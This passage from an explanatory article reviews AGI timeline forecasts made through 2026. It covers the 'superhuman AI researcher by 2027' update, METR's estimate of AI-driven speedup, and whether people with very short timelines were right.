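The forecasters also tried extrapolating revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, and all three methods gave similar dates. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, much as critics had said of people who adjusted Cotra's 2020 model.

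The largest recent change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

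They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That implies that AI multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution, and at the low end AI adds rather little. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

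Broader groups still give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had a median of 2050 in spring 2026, assuming that most of the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived. By contrast, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its predictions in October with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on how to grade that prediction, Lee (2026) points out that the report never defines AGI. The same events could therefore be used in a year's time to judge the prediction right or wrong.

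### Were the people with very short timelines right?

Rapid progress since 2022 is evidence for very short timelines only to the extent that people with longer timelines expected slower progress. For example, an observer in 2022 might have thought there was a 25% chance that the people expecting AGI by about 2030 were right. If the progress that followed was four times as likely on their view as on the alternatives, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, which is a 57% chance.

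A ratio of four is reasonable against someone who thought language models would never reason through a long problem, but too high against Barnett, who expected AI to do well on tests and still take decades to transform the economy. The record scores were only somewhat surprising on his view, so they are weak evidence for shorter timelines over his. A better test would be a question on which the two sides made different predictions, such as whether AI greatly speeds up AI research. This makes METR's estimate important, though it is uncertain.

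People with the very shortest timelines have already done badly. Anyone who gave AGI a 90% chance by the end of 2026 was almost certainly wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now, though he thought many more people had been wrong to dismiss it as science fiction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the loudest predictions, so its record is weak evidence of how careful forecasters have done.

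A forecast of early AGI can also turn out right for reasons the forecaster did not have. Many people in 2022 had shortened their timelines partly because their friends had. If AGI arrives in 2029, their forecasts will look accurate, but that won't show that copying friends is a sound method. The reasoning that has gained the most support came from people who, like Kokotajlo, predicted the intermediate steps.

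Even a correct forecast of what AI can do may give the wrong date for its effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

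Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where new tools have to fit existing rules and habits. It is weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own systems at once and have strong reasons to do so. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are about work inside these companies, and they assume that nobody slows it down. Such a system could arrive on time while most of the economy still looked much as it did in 2026. People who had forecast AGI would then claim success, even though the change that others had forecast, one as large as the industrial revolution, had not yet happened.
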